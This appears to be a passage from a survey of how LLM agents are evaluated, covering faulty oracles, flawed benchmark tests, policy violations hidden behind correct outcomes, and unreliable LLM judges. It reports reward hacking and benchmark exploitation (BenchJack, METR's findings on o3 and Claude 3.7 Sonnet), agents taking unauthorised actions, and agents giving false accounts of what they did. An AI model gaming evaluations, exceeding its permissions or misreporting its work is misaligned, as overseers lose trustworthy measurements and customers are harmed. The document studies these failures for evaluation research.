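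This fault does not affect the benchmark's own first score, because the oracle has already hashed the agent's database. The wrong labels came from Chen's own software, which scored each run again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the second scoring compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would therefore pass the database check.

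Chen could not repeat the runs exactly because the provider offered neither fixed random seeds nor permanent model versions, so Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database. The number of runs passing the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay was probably accurate, since all 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character, and 137 runs that had never gone through the faulty code kept their old database labels.

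The fault produced 1,244 false passes and no false fails. Its sensitivity was therefore 1, and its specificity was only 0.17, because the second read failed just 247 of the 1,491 bad runs. These figures allow a test of the correction formula on each agent:

| Agent | Success, second read | Success after replay | Specificity | Formula with the pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 0.06 | 88% |
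| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 0.09 | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 0.15 | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 0.30 | 13% |
| All | 94.3% | 65.5% | 0.17 | 65.5% |

The formula necessarily gets the overall rate right, but its estimates for individual agents are too inaccurate to use. It overstates DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 23 points and understates Qwen3.8-Flash by 39. With an oracle this lenient, the formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is close to zero, so small differences in specificity cause large errors. Evaluators should use the formula only if sensitivity and specificity add up to well over 1, and should preferably estimate both separately for each agent.

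Replay also moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Its original lead of 0.28 points was well within the margin of error, and so is Qwen3.7-Plus's new lead of 1.2 points over Qwen3.8-Max. The corrected success rates may still be slightly too high, because Chen kept the lenient text search.

The same oracle can also contaminate trajectory data. Chen cites a report by YangzeLiu, a user of the benchmark's code repository, that the oracle appends the reference actions to the agent's recorded actions. In a public archive of τ-bench airline runs, 1,523 of 2,334 records ended with reference actions, and 58 contained the complete reference solution even though the agent had made no tool calls. A trajectory score computed from these records would partly compare the reference with itself.

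### Faulty tests and answer keys

A more common problem is that the tests or the expected answers are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the original tests had not exercised, and generated plausible but incorrect patches to write further tests against. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

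The correction formula uses the share of bad patches that pass, not the share of passing patches that are bad. Under stronger tests, the top agent's passes fell from 394 to 311. If the stronger tests are right and the original ones rejected no good patches, 83 of the agent's 189 bad patches (44%) had passed the original tests, which gives those tests a specificity of 0.56.

These errors are larger than most differences at the top of the leaderboard. Dong and colleagues analysed the same corrected verdicts and found that neighbouring agents are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the stronger tests reject between 10.8% and 23.2% of an agent's passing patches. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the new order of neighbours is no more trustworthy than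 the old one. The stronger tests were more useful for separating groups of agents. Before the correction, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader. Afterwards, only five were in the leading group.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Like an exact trajectory match, a test written with one solution in mind can reject a correct solution that differs from it.

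The original tests have this problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed and rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reported that percentage as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark if all the others were sound.

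OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. In such cases the "passed" label may be correct, because the patch fixes the bug, but it isn't evidence that the model could fix a bug it had never seen.

Answer keys for database comparisons contain similar mistakes. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some expected answers contain the wrong passenger details, and others contradict the airline's policy, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, HAL's page for the remaining 26 tasks. If the key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later corrected many of these tasks in *τ³-Bench*, using audits and fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others.

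Repairing tasks can have dramatic effects on individual scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, whose agents work through a command line. These are the average pass rates for four of the repaired tasks:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `install-windows-3.11` | 0.0% | 23.3% |
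| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Most of the large changes were increases, which suggests that the old versions had mainly been failing good work. The old version of `overfull-hbox` instead accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects, because an error in building its environment left the evaluator without the correct answer.

As agents improve, false fails make up a larger share of recorded failures. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good runs and passes no bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of 50% is marked as failing 52.5% of its runs, and only 2.5 of those percentage points are false fails. At a true success rate of 95%, the agent is marked as failing 9.75% of its runs, and 4.75 of those points, almost half, are false fails. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight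 months, so auditing the remaining failures there is already worthwhile.

A correct label can still leave out useful information. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, and then reduce it to pass or fail. On one task, every run by three models passed, but Claude Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models. The pass/fail label is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the program is fast enough, but one who wants to rank the models should keep the measured speed.

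### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions for a trustworthy result. Outcome validity means that the evaluator reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into checks, such as whether the agent can access the correct answers and whether somebody has verified the test cases. The checklist also covers what developers should report, including known flaws and statistical uncertainty.

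Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven with task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. The best-known example is again from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks and scores higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passes 35%.

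The database comparison is correct here, since nothing should have changed and nothing did. But the pass does not show that the agent understood the airline's rules. Mistral-7B's high score on ToolSandbox's impossible tasks had the same explanation. A benchmark could partly fix this problem by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible.

Labelling errors also led to underestimates of performance. In OSWorld's tasks for the Chrome browser, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues helped to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, using the checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 points. Much of that overestimate came from an evaluator that checked for signs of an attack but not whether the attack had worked.

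An agent may also pass by manipulating the evaluation. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found working exploits in all ten benchmarks tested and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. Many of the 219 flaws it identified let the agent affect the evaluator, see the answers or alter evidence that the evaluator relied on.

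BenchJack was looking for exploits on purpose, so its results don't mean that the published scores on those benchmarks are fake. But Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being asked to. The correction formula offers little protection against this. An evaluator might measure specificity on ordinary failures and find that the oracle catches 95% of them, but the oracle will catch almost none of the failures produced by an agent that has learned to exploit it.

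Some benchmarks are easier to repair than others. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack in a loop that alternated between finding exploits and fixing the flaws behind them. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack could find no more exploits within three rounds.

### Testing and repairing the oracle

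The simplest way to test an oracle is to give it runs whose correct verdict is obvious. Chen uses three of these known-answer controls. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, and so must a run that gives the required answer without making the required changes. The reference solution must pass, and so must a run that writes a required answer in another accepted form. The do-nothing control would have exposed the contaminated second read immediately.

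Chen combines the three controls with five checks on the oracle's own behaviour. For example, scoring a run must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same data. To test these eight checks, Chen planted each of 21 defects in three oracles, two from τ-bench and one written for the purpose. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the intact oracle, and the checks detected 54 of them. All three misses involved the same defect, which makes the oracle hide its own errors.

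That result doesn't estimate how many unknown defects the checks would find, because Chen wrote all the planted ones. The checks also missed the text search that accepts "800" for "80", because none of the controls contained a nearly correct number. Planting defects is still worthwhile because it shows which kinds of error the controls would miss. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing computer-use agents, applies a similar idea to evidence. It tests whether its evaluator accepts valid records and rejects deliberately corrupted ones.

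Replay can correct old labels without running the agent again, as it did for Chen's 4,320 runs. It requires a complete record of the agent's tool calls and a database that the evaluator can reset. Replay can go wrong if a tool's result depends on the current time, or if a tool changes the data and then reports an error. Chen could not transfer the full set of checks to AppWorld because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state there.

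Sometimes the stored evidence doesn't settle whether a run succeeded. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou (2026) that labels such runs "unknown" and reports a range for the success rate. If $P$ of $N$ runs certainly passed and $U$ are unknown, the range is

$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right]$$

If an agent has 60 passes, 25 failures and 15 unknown outcomes, its success rate is between 60% and 75%. An evaluator could not tell whether it was better than an agent with a range of 65% to 70%. Gao and Zhou examined 300 retail runs from τ³-bench and found only one with missing evidence about the final state, but in 24 the benchmark's label contradicted the recorded actions. Reporting a range accounts for missing records, but it doesn't correct wrong labels on runs with complete records.

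*AgentEval* (2026) likewise keeps "unknown" as a separate verdict and adds "invalid". EnvOS checks whether a run was valid before scoring the agent, so that a fault in the test environment doesn't count as the agent's failure.

Some labels can't be corrected because there is no agreed answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-processing tasks, accepts more harmless differences, such as "true" in place of 1. Experts also examined 30 columns of data whose expected values seemed wrong. Any two experts agreed on the correct interpretation only 57.8% of the time on average, so the developers deleted those columns, 1.2% of the total.

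## Correct results reached by forbidden steps

Some rules govern how an agent reaches a result. A customer-service agent may have to check who the customer is, ask for confirmation before paying out money, and keep out of other customers' files. Even very recent models break such rules. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which places agents in simulated workplaces, has a task where the agent schedules programmes for a TV station. The agent must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. In one run, Astra 6.2 made the offer without approval, and the advertiser replied as if the slot were available.

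### Why the final state is not enough

An oracle that checks only the final state can't detect whether the agent asked for confirmation, or whether it read a stranger's file, because neither action changes that state. Comparing the database more carefully doesn't help unless the software records those actions.

An agent that skips a required step often still reaches the correct result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who wants to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If the agent accepts this without checking and the customer is right, the final state is correct. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss because the same behaviour would have given a dishonest customer a refund.

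Other duties have nothing to do with getting the right result. Among other failures, *GroundEval* tests for an agent answering an engineer's question from a record that only the sales department may see. The answer can be true, and reading the record changes nothing in the database, but the engineer has learned something they had no right to know. That breach of confidentiality is a harm in itself, whereas skipping the check of a booking date does no harm if the booking really is recent, because the check is only a means to a correct cancellation.

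### Checking a rule against the log

An evaluator can test such duties directly by writing each one as a condition on the log of the run. At the refund desk, the rule is that the eligibility check E must come before the refund R. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th tool call,

$$\text{for every } j \text{ with } c_j = R, \text{ there is an } i < j \text{ with } c_i = E$$

A program goes through the log from the start, notes when it meets E, and reports a violation if it reaches R first. The table applies this rule to the earlier refund-desk runs, together with a simple outcome check that the refunds add up to €80:

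| Run | E before R | Refunds total €80 | Both | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no check | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| B: clumsy | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| D: no refund | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| F: late check | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| €80 paid twice | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| G: short | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| H: two instalments | pass | pass | pass | pass |

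Together, the two conditions give the correct verdict on all seven runs. The merged graphs, the required writes and the milestones each failed to do so. It helps that whoever wrote the conditions knew what could go wrong. Run D passes the rule because it paid no refund, so there was nothing to check beforehand, but the outcome check catches its failure.

Unlike a similarity score, a rule check tests one stated condition and is unaffected by other variation, such as extra lookups or unusual routes. Edit similarity falls by the same amount whichever reference call is missing, but the rule check's result changes only if that call is E. A rule check also needs no reference run, so it can check live traffic.

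The simplest form of this rule is too weak, though. An agent could satisfy it by checking one order and refunding another, or by learning that the order doesn't qualify and paying anyway. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long policy documents, agents frequently failed in the second way, running the required check and then acting against its result. A better rule would require an earlier E on the same order that approved at least the amount refunded.

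Even this version passes the run that pays €80 twice, since each payment is within the approved €80. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) discusses such cases, where every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. To catch the double refund, the rule has to add up the payments.

Rules of this kind cannot detect some errors. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replayed 100 runs by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through a set of rules based on an airline-style policy document. The model made wrongful writes in 23% of the runs, but the rules fired in only 3%. The rules could not catch wrong arguments or misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

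A rule can also define verification too narrowly. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a test in which an agent read the member counts and recent messages of two Slack channels before archiving them. The rule still reported a violation because it accepted only one particular information request as verification.

### How often successful runs break rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5, which was also one of the three models, then judged every run on six points:

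- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls
- whether it reported the data it had retrieved correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's direct questions

Each of the six answers is 1 or 0, and the gated score is the benchmark's own verdict multiplied by all six, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that the benchmark passes but that contains a violation.

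They also report Pass^4, the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts at every task, its success rate is 75% and its Pass^4 is 0.

| Model and domain | Success, original → gated | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4, original → gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 → 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 → 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 → 0.04 |
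| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 → 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 → 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 → 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 → 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 → 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 → 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 → 0.02 |

The gate lowers Pass^4 more sharply than the success rate because a single violation in four attempts fails the task. If GPT-5's violations in retail had been spread evenly over its successes, about 0.73⁴, or 28%, of the tasks it solved in all four attempts would have passed the gate, giving a Pass^4 of 0.16. The actual figure is 0.24, so the violations must be concentrated on certain tasks.

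Newer models do no better on a benchmark with stricter grading. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care. The agent must, for example, have the patient's consent before it shares records and get each fact from a source that can confirm it. A program checks each action as the agent takes it, and no LLM judge contributes to the grade. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of them (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both passed all checks in 52.5%.

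*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and score runs against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had a perfect score on τ²-bench in 58 runs, 48 of which contained at least one violation.

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for violations instead of waiting for them to occur. It collects business rules for τ²-bench's three domains and refines them into 551 specifications, each with a situation, a request and a required response. For example, a customer whose insurance doesn't cover their reason for cancelling might ask to cancel anyway, and the agent must refuse. The system then sets up a matching database and simulated customer. It turned 504 specifications into tests and ran each three times per model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated 89 specifications and Qwen-3.8-Flash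 violated 121.

About 60% of the runs with a violation could not be detected from the final state. In 42% of such runs by DeepSeek and 37% by Qwen, the database had not changed. In the other undetectable runs, the agent left a state that a compliant run could also have produced. For example, Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The database then looks as if Bob had asked for the bag.

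Rabinovich and colleagues used generated guard code, which lists the information an agent must have before each write. They counted a near miss if no earlier call had supplied that information or an equivalent. Six models each made 200 runs on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of runs with a write action were near misses with the correct final state. The share is lower because the denominator includes failed runs. Qwen2.5-72b made writes in 144 runs and succeeded in about 78, so its 12 near misses are 8% of the runs with writes but 15% of the successful ones.

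Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, applied a similar test to individual write calls by a GPT-5.4 agent. They also checked its telecom runs against the order of steps in the support manual. Finally, *LEANGUARD* (2026) had an LLM judge look only for executed calls that broke τ²-bench's policies. The results vary widely:

| Source | What counts as a violation | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
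| Sharma, Barke and Zorn | breaking any extracted rule | 83% | successful runs |
| Cao and colleagues | any of six faults in actions or statements | 27–78% | successful runs |
| Kang and colleagues, telecom | departing from the required procedure | 65% | successful runs |
| Kang and colleagues, retail | a write without a required lookup | 48% | writes in successful runs |
| Kang and colleagues, airline | a write without a required lookup | 25% | writes in successful runs |
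| Vasudevan and colleagues | acting without permission or evidence, or a prohibited action | 28% | successful runs |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | a write without required information, but a correct result | 8–17% | runs with a write |
| *LEANGUARD* | an executed call that breaks policy | 9.7% | all runs |

### Serious violations and matters of form

Much of this spread comes from what each study counts. AgentPex found 723 violations in Claude's 140 runs, successful or not. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. Sharma, Barke and Zorn report these instances in 128 of the 140 runs. If all 128 runs contain the pattern, only 12 lack it, and ten of those are the successful runs with no violation at all. At most two of the 48 flagged successes would then lack the pattern, so the headline figure of 83% could be almost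 entirely a count of runs that contain it.

The rule has some purpose, since a message sent with a call can't report the call's result, but it is hard to see who is harmed when an agent breaks it. Quan and colleagues excluded the same rule from their results because their two models broke it in 69% and 32% of ordinary tests, whatever the test was about. AgentPex also found more serious violations, including seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, skipped the required customer authentication.

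Cao and colleagues count a success as corrupt for what the agent said as well as for what it did. They read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and classified 178 errors, of which 95 were false or unsupported statements about policy or data. Only 50 of the 131 runs had a policy-compliance error, meaning the agent made a forbidden decision, took a forbidden action or skipped a required check. If only those runs counted, the corrupt share in the airline domain would be about 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral.

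Statements can do damage too. In one run, Kimi told a customer that a flight leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed Gold membership, saw that the membership was regular, and still described the customer as a Gold member when passing the case to a human colleague. The database was correct, but the colleague might well have paid compensation because of that note. In a much less serious error, Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the cabin can be upgraded. The gate gives all these errors the same weight, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

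The violations in BABA-Bench look more serious as a group. In 164 of the 254 successful runs that broke a rule, the agent acted without a required permission. Most permission failures across the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

### Who wrote the rules and who applied them

A rule check depends on the quality of its rules, and language models wrote many of the rules in these studies. GPT-5 mini writes AgentPex's rules and also judges whether the agent followed them. In a small manual check, all 13 sampled violations were real, and nine of ten sampled rules were fully supported by the agent's instructions. However, AgentPex also has the model predict a plan for each task and penalises departures from it, so part of the score is a comparison with a reference run, though one that no agent carried out. In one example, it marked an agent down for not looking up two reservations again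 after cancelling them.

Quan and colleagues found that 88% of their 551 specifications were correct. Of the 66 incorrect ones, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the instructions or tool descriptions, and 17 left out a condition. Many of the correct ones were implicit, meaning that nobody had written them down, such as the rule that only a reservation's owner may change it. Half of the specifications that DeepSeek violated were implicit. Few businesses would accept an agent that charged Bob for Alice's bag, but whoever wrote the instructions and tools is partly at fault.

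The code that applies a rule also needs checking, because its errors can inflate the number of violations. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write programs to search a run for the required information, and compared the results with one author's annotations of about 400 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's program made no errors. GPT-5.1-Codex's program missed information that was there, so it reported near-miss rates of 17% and 20% for two agents whose true rate was 7%. The published rates use Claude Sonnet 4's program.

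Deterministic checks can report many false failures when their rules don't fit the situation. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests of policy compliance and reports that 58% of failed checks are for required calls that the agent never made, while calls in the wrong order are rare. Quan and colleagues confirmed only 16 of the 281 failures that these tests reported for DeepSeek. This is partly because the tests have no simulated customer and instruct the agent not to ask for confirmation, so the reviewers did not count a missing confirmation as a fault. They confirmed 161 of the 195 failures reported by AgenTest's own oracle, which combines fixed checks with an LLM judge.

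Manual review supported GPT-5's judgments in Cao and colleagues' study more strongly, confirming between 94% and 95% of each model's corrupt successes in the airline domain. Most flagged runs therefore contained a violation, but the review didn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. Human review is also an imperfect standard, since Im's two annotators often disagreed about policy compliance.

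The choice of rules can determine whether a test finds any violations. In the telecom domain, Kang and colleagues found no writes that lacked a required lookup. But when two of them drew up rules from the policy and support manual, including the order of the steps, only 28 of the agent's 79 successful runs followed the procedure. The first test covered only the agent's own writes, but most of the work in telecom is telling customers what to do with their phones.

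### The case for scoring outcomes alone

Someone who cares only about results could say that these telecom figures support judging agents by outcomes alone. In 51 of the 79 successful runs, the agent solved the problem without following the procedure, and a customer whose phone works again has little reason to care which setting the agent checked first. When Kang and colleagues put the whole workflow in the agent's instructions, the number of successful runs that followed the procedure rose from 28 to 63, but total successes went from 79 to 78.

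Process rules can also penalise better methods, since a rule written for a weaker model may only slow down a stronger one. AgentPex recorded 11 cases in which an agent did a sum itself instead of calling the calculator it had been told to use. Sharma, Barke and Zorn ask whether this is a bug or a feature, because an agent that gets the sum right without the calculator has saved a call.

A gate with many checks is also more likely to fail a clean run by mistake. If each of six checks wrongly flags 3% of clean runs, and the errors are independent, a perfect agent will fail the gate about 17% of the time. Cao and colleagues' manual review suggests that their gate did much better than this, but a team with a weaker judge might not.

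The best argument for outcome-only scoring is that skipping a step that matters will eventually produce a bad outcome. At the refund desk, an evaluator could include some orders that don't qualify for a refund. An agent that never checks eligibility would refund them and fail the database comparison, so the evaluator wouldn't need a rule about which steps the agent takes.

This works for duties that are a means to a correct result, if the evaluator thinks of the right cases. In AgenTest, DeepSeek violated only 6 of the 504 specifications tested when the simulated customers behaved normally. It violated another 83 when customers did things like supplying a value that the agent should have looked up, or agreeing to a change before hearing the details. A benchmark with only cooperative customers would have missed nearly all of these violations, and an agent in public use may meet customers who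 don't cooperate.

Adding test cases doesn't help outcome checks catch a breach of duty when the breach is itself the harm. An agent that shares a patient's records without consent may send them to the right clinic every time, and the final state would then never be wrong. The person who wants only results is also often not the person the rule protects, so one person can get what they asked for while another is harmed.

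The objection to rigid procedures is a good reason to write fewer and looser rules. Rabinovich and colleagues accept any earlier call that supplied the necessary information, so the agent doesn't have to follow one fixed path. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, requires an explanation before acting only for writes that are irreversible or have financial consequences, and instructs its judge not to invent disclosure requirements. Evaluators can also report outcomes and violations separately, as Vasudevan and colleagues do, so that readers can ignore violations of rules they don't care about.

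When a program can check a rule, the business could enforce it in the tool itself. If `issue_refund` rejected any order without a completed eligibility check, runs A and F could not happen, and scoring the outcome alone would be enough for that rule. Quan and colleagues recommend this kind of enforcement for ownership, argument values and the order of calls. It doesn't work for duties that depend on what the agent and the customer said, such as getting the customer's agreement to the refund or describing the policy truthfully. A person or a model has to read the conversation to check those.

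## LLM judges of trajectories, tested against labels

A benchmark task comes with a correct final database or a reference run, but a deployed agent that handles refunds has neither, because nobody has worked out in advance what each customer should get. Im reports that teams usually have an LLM judge the agent's trajectories instead, and treat its verdict as if it were a benchmark score.

### What a judge can see

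A judge can only detect faults that show up in what it reads, and judges differ widely in what they get to read:

| The judge reads | Refund-desk faults it could detect |
|---|---|
| the request and the reply | a reply that leaves the request unresolved or contradicts itself |
| every step | the missing refund in run D, by comparing the reply with the calls |
| every step and the policy | the missing eligibility check in run A and the late one in run F |
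| every step and a reference run | any departure from the reference, harmful or not |
| every step, with tools to query the database | a record that differs from what the agent reported |

These are upper limits, since a judge may overlook evidence that it has in front of it.

### Faulty runs and their clean parents

The refund-desk judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 184 of 300 faulty runs and 33 of 100 clean ones. Mohammadi shows that most of this apparent detection is not real.

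Each faulty run is a correct run with one edited step, so it has a "clean parent" that handles the same request without the fault. Paired discrimination is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\hat{y}(\tau_k) - \hat{y}(\tau_k^{0})\big)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is a faulty run, $\tau_k^{0}$ is its clean parent, and $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise. A judge that flags eight of ten faulty runs and eight of their ten parents has a recall (also called sensitivity) of 80% but a paired discrimination of 0.

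There are 50 runs with each type of fault. The table compares the reply-only judge with a judge that sees every step and has instructions to check each one. Both use Qwen2.5-14B.

| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| fetches the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
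| refunds without the eligibility check | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| stops early and sends a holding message | yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

For the first four fault types, the reply is identical to the clean parent's, so the reply-only judge could not have detected the fault. These types still account for 109 of its 184 correct alarms. Their recall reflects how often the judge flags clean replies, which depends on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of 50 clean runs in which the order had expired, was non-refundable or belonged to somebody else. Two of the fault types have higher recall because they can only occur where money is due, which is where the judge flagged most clean replies.

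The recall figures aren't stable. Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model, instructions and runs, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model, and recall on the four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

Over all the paired runs, the reply-only judge's discrimination is +0.16. Subtracting its 33% false-alarm rate from its 61% recall gives a higher figure, +0.28, because the clean runs as a group contain more of the requests that the judge never flags. The AUROC of 0.64 calculated earlier for this judge is too high for the same reason. On the paired runs, the equivalent figure is about 0.58.

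If 5% of live traffic were faulty, this judge's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) would be only 0.09. Out of 1,000 requests, it would flag 31 of the 50 faulty runs and 314 of the 950 clean ones. If live traffic had the same mix of faults as the test, about 18 of those 31 runs would have faults that were invisible to the judge.

The step-checking judge did far better, raising no false alarms in 100 clean runs. But 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, which would reduce its precision in the same traffic to 0.55.

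Its advantage comes partly from the steps it is given and partly from its instructions. Mohammadi also tested a judge that was given every step but told to judge only the reply. On the four types that leave the reply unchanged, this judge's discrimination was +0.69. It caught every refund that was unchecked or of the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs that looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

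Showing the judge the steps did not make it check the reply against them. The invented promises came in four wordings. The step-checking judge flagged one of them, an apologetic offer of a voucher, in all eight runs, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs combined. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trajectory. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because all three usually missed the same promises.

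These results come from small models, and a stronger judge would probably catch more of the promises. But any judge that reads only the request and the reply would get the same zeros in the table, however capable it is.

Injected faults can also be easier to spot than real ones. When Qwen2.5-14B itself handled 60 refund-desk requests, a rule checker and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all early stops. A rerun of the step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote as if it had resolved the case, which never happened in the runs with injected faults.

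### A consistent judge and 11 forbidden writes

In one of Im's τ²-bench runs, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The agent should refuse because the policy doesn't allow the cancellation, but it calls `cancel_reservation` and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's scoring fails the run because the final database is wrong. An LLM judge passes it. A third evaluator checks only whether the task called for a database write and whether one happened, and it reports a write that the task didn't call for.

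The judge in the main experiment was GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy. Its verdicts were almost always consistent with each other (98.2%), but they matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the 2,160 runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the benchmark failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the benchmark passed.

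To find out which was right, Im used the human labels for 120 of the runs, weighted to represent all 2,160. A fourth evaluator was the same judge with the policy document added to its instructions. The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the human labels, next to a rule that answers "yes" every time:

| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on whether to write |
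|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| two-fact check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge did barely better than marking every trajectory as a pass. Giving it the full text of long transcripts, instead of the shortened versions it had first received, changed very little.

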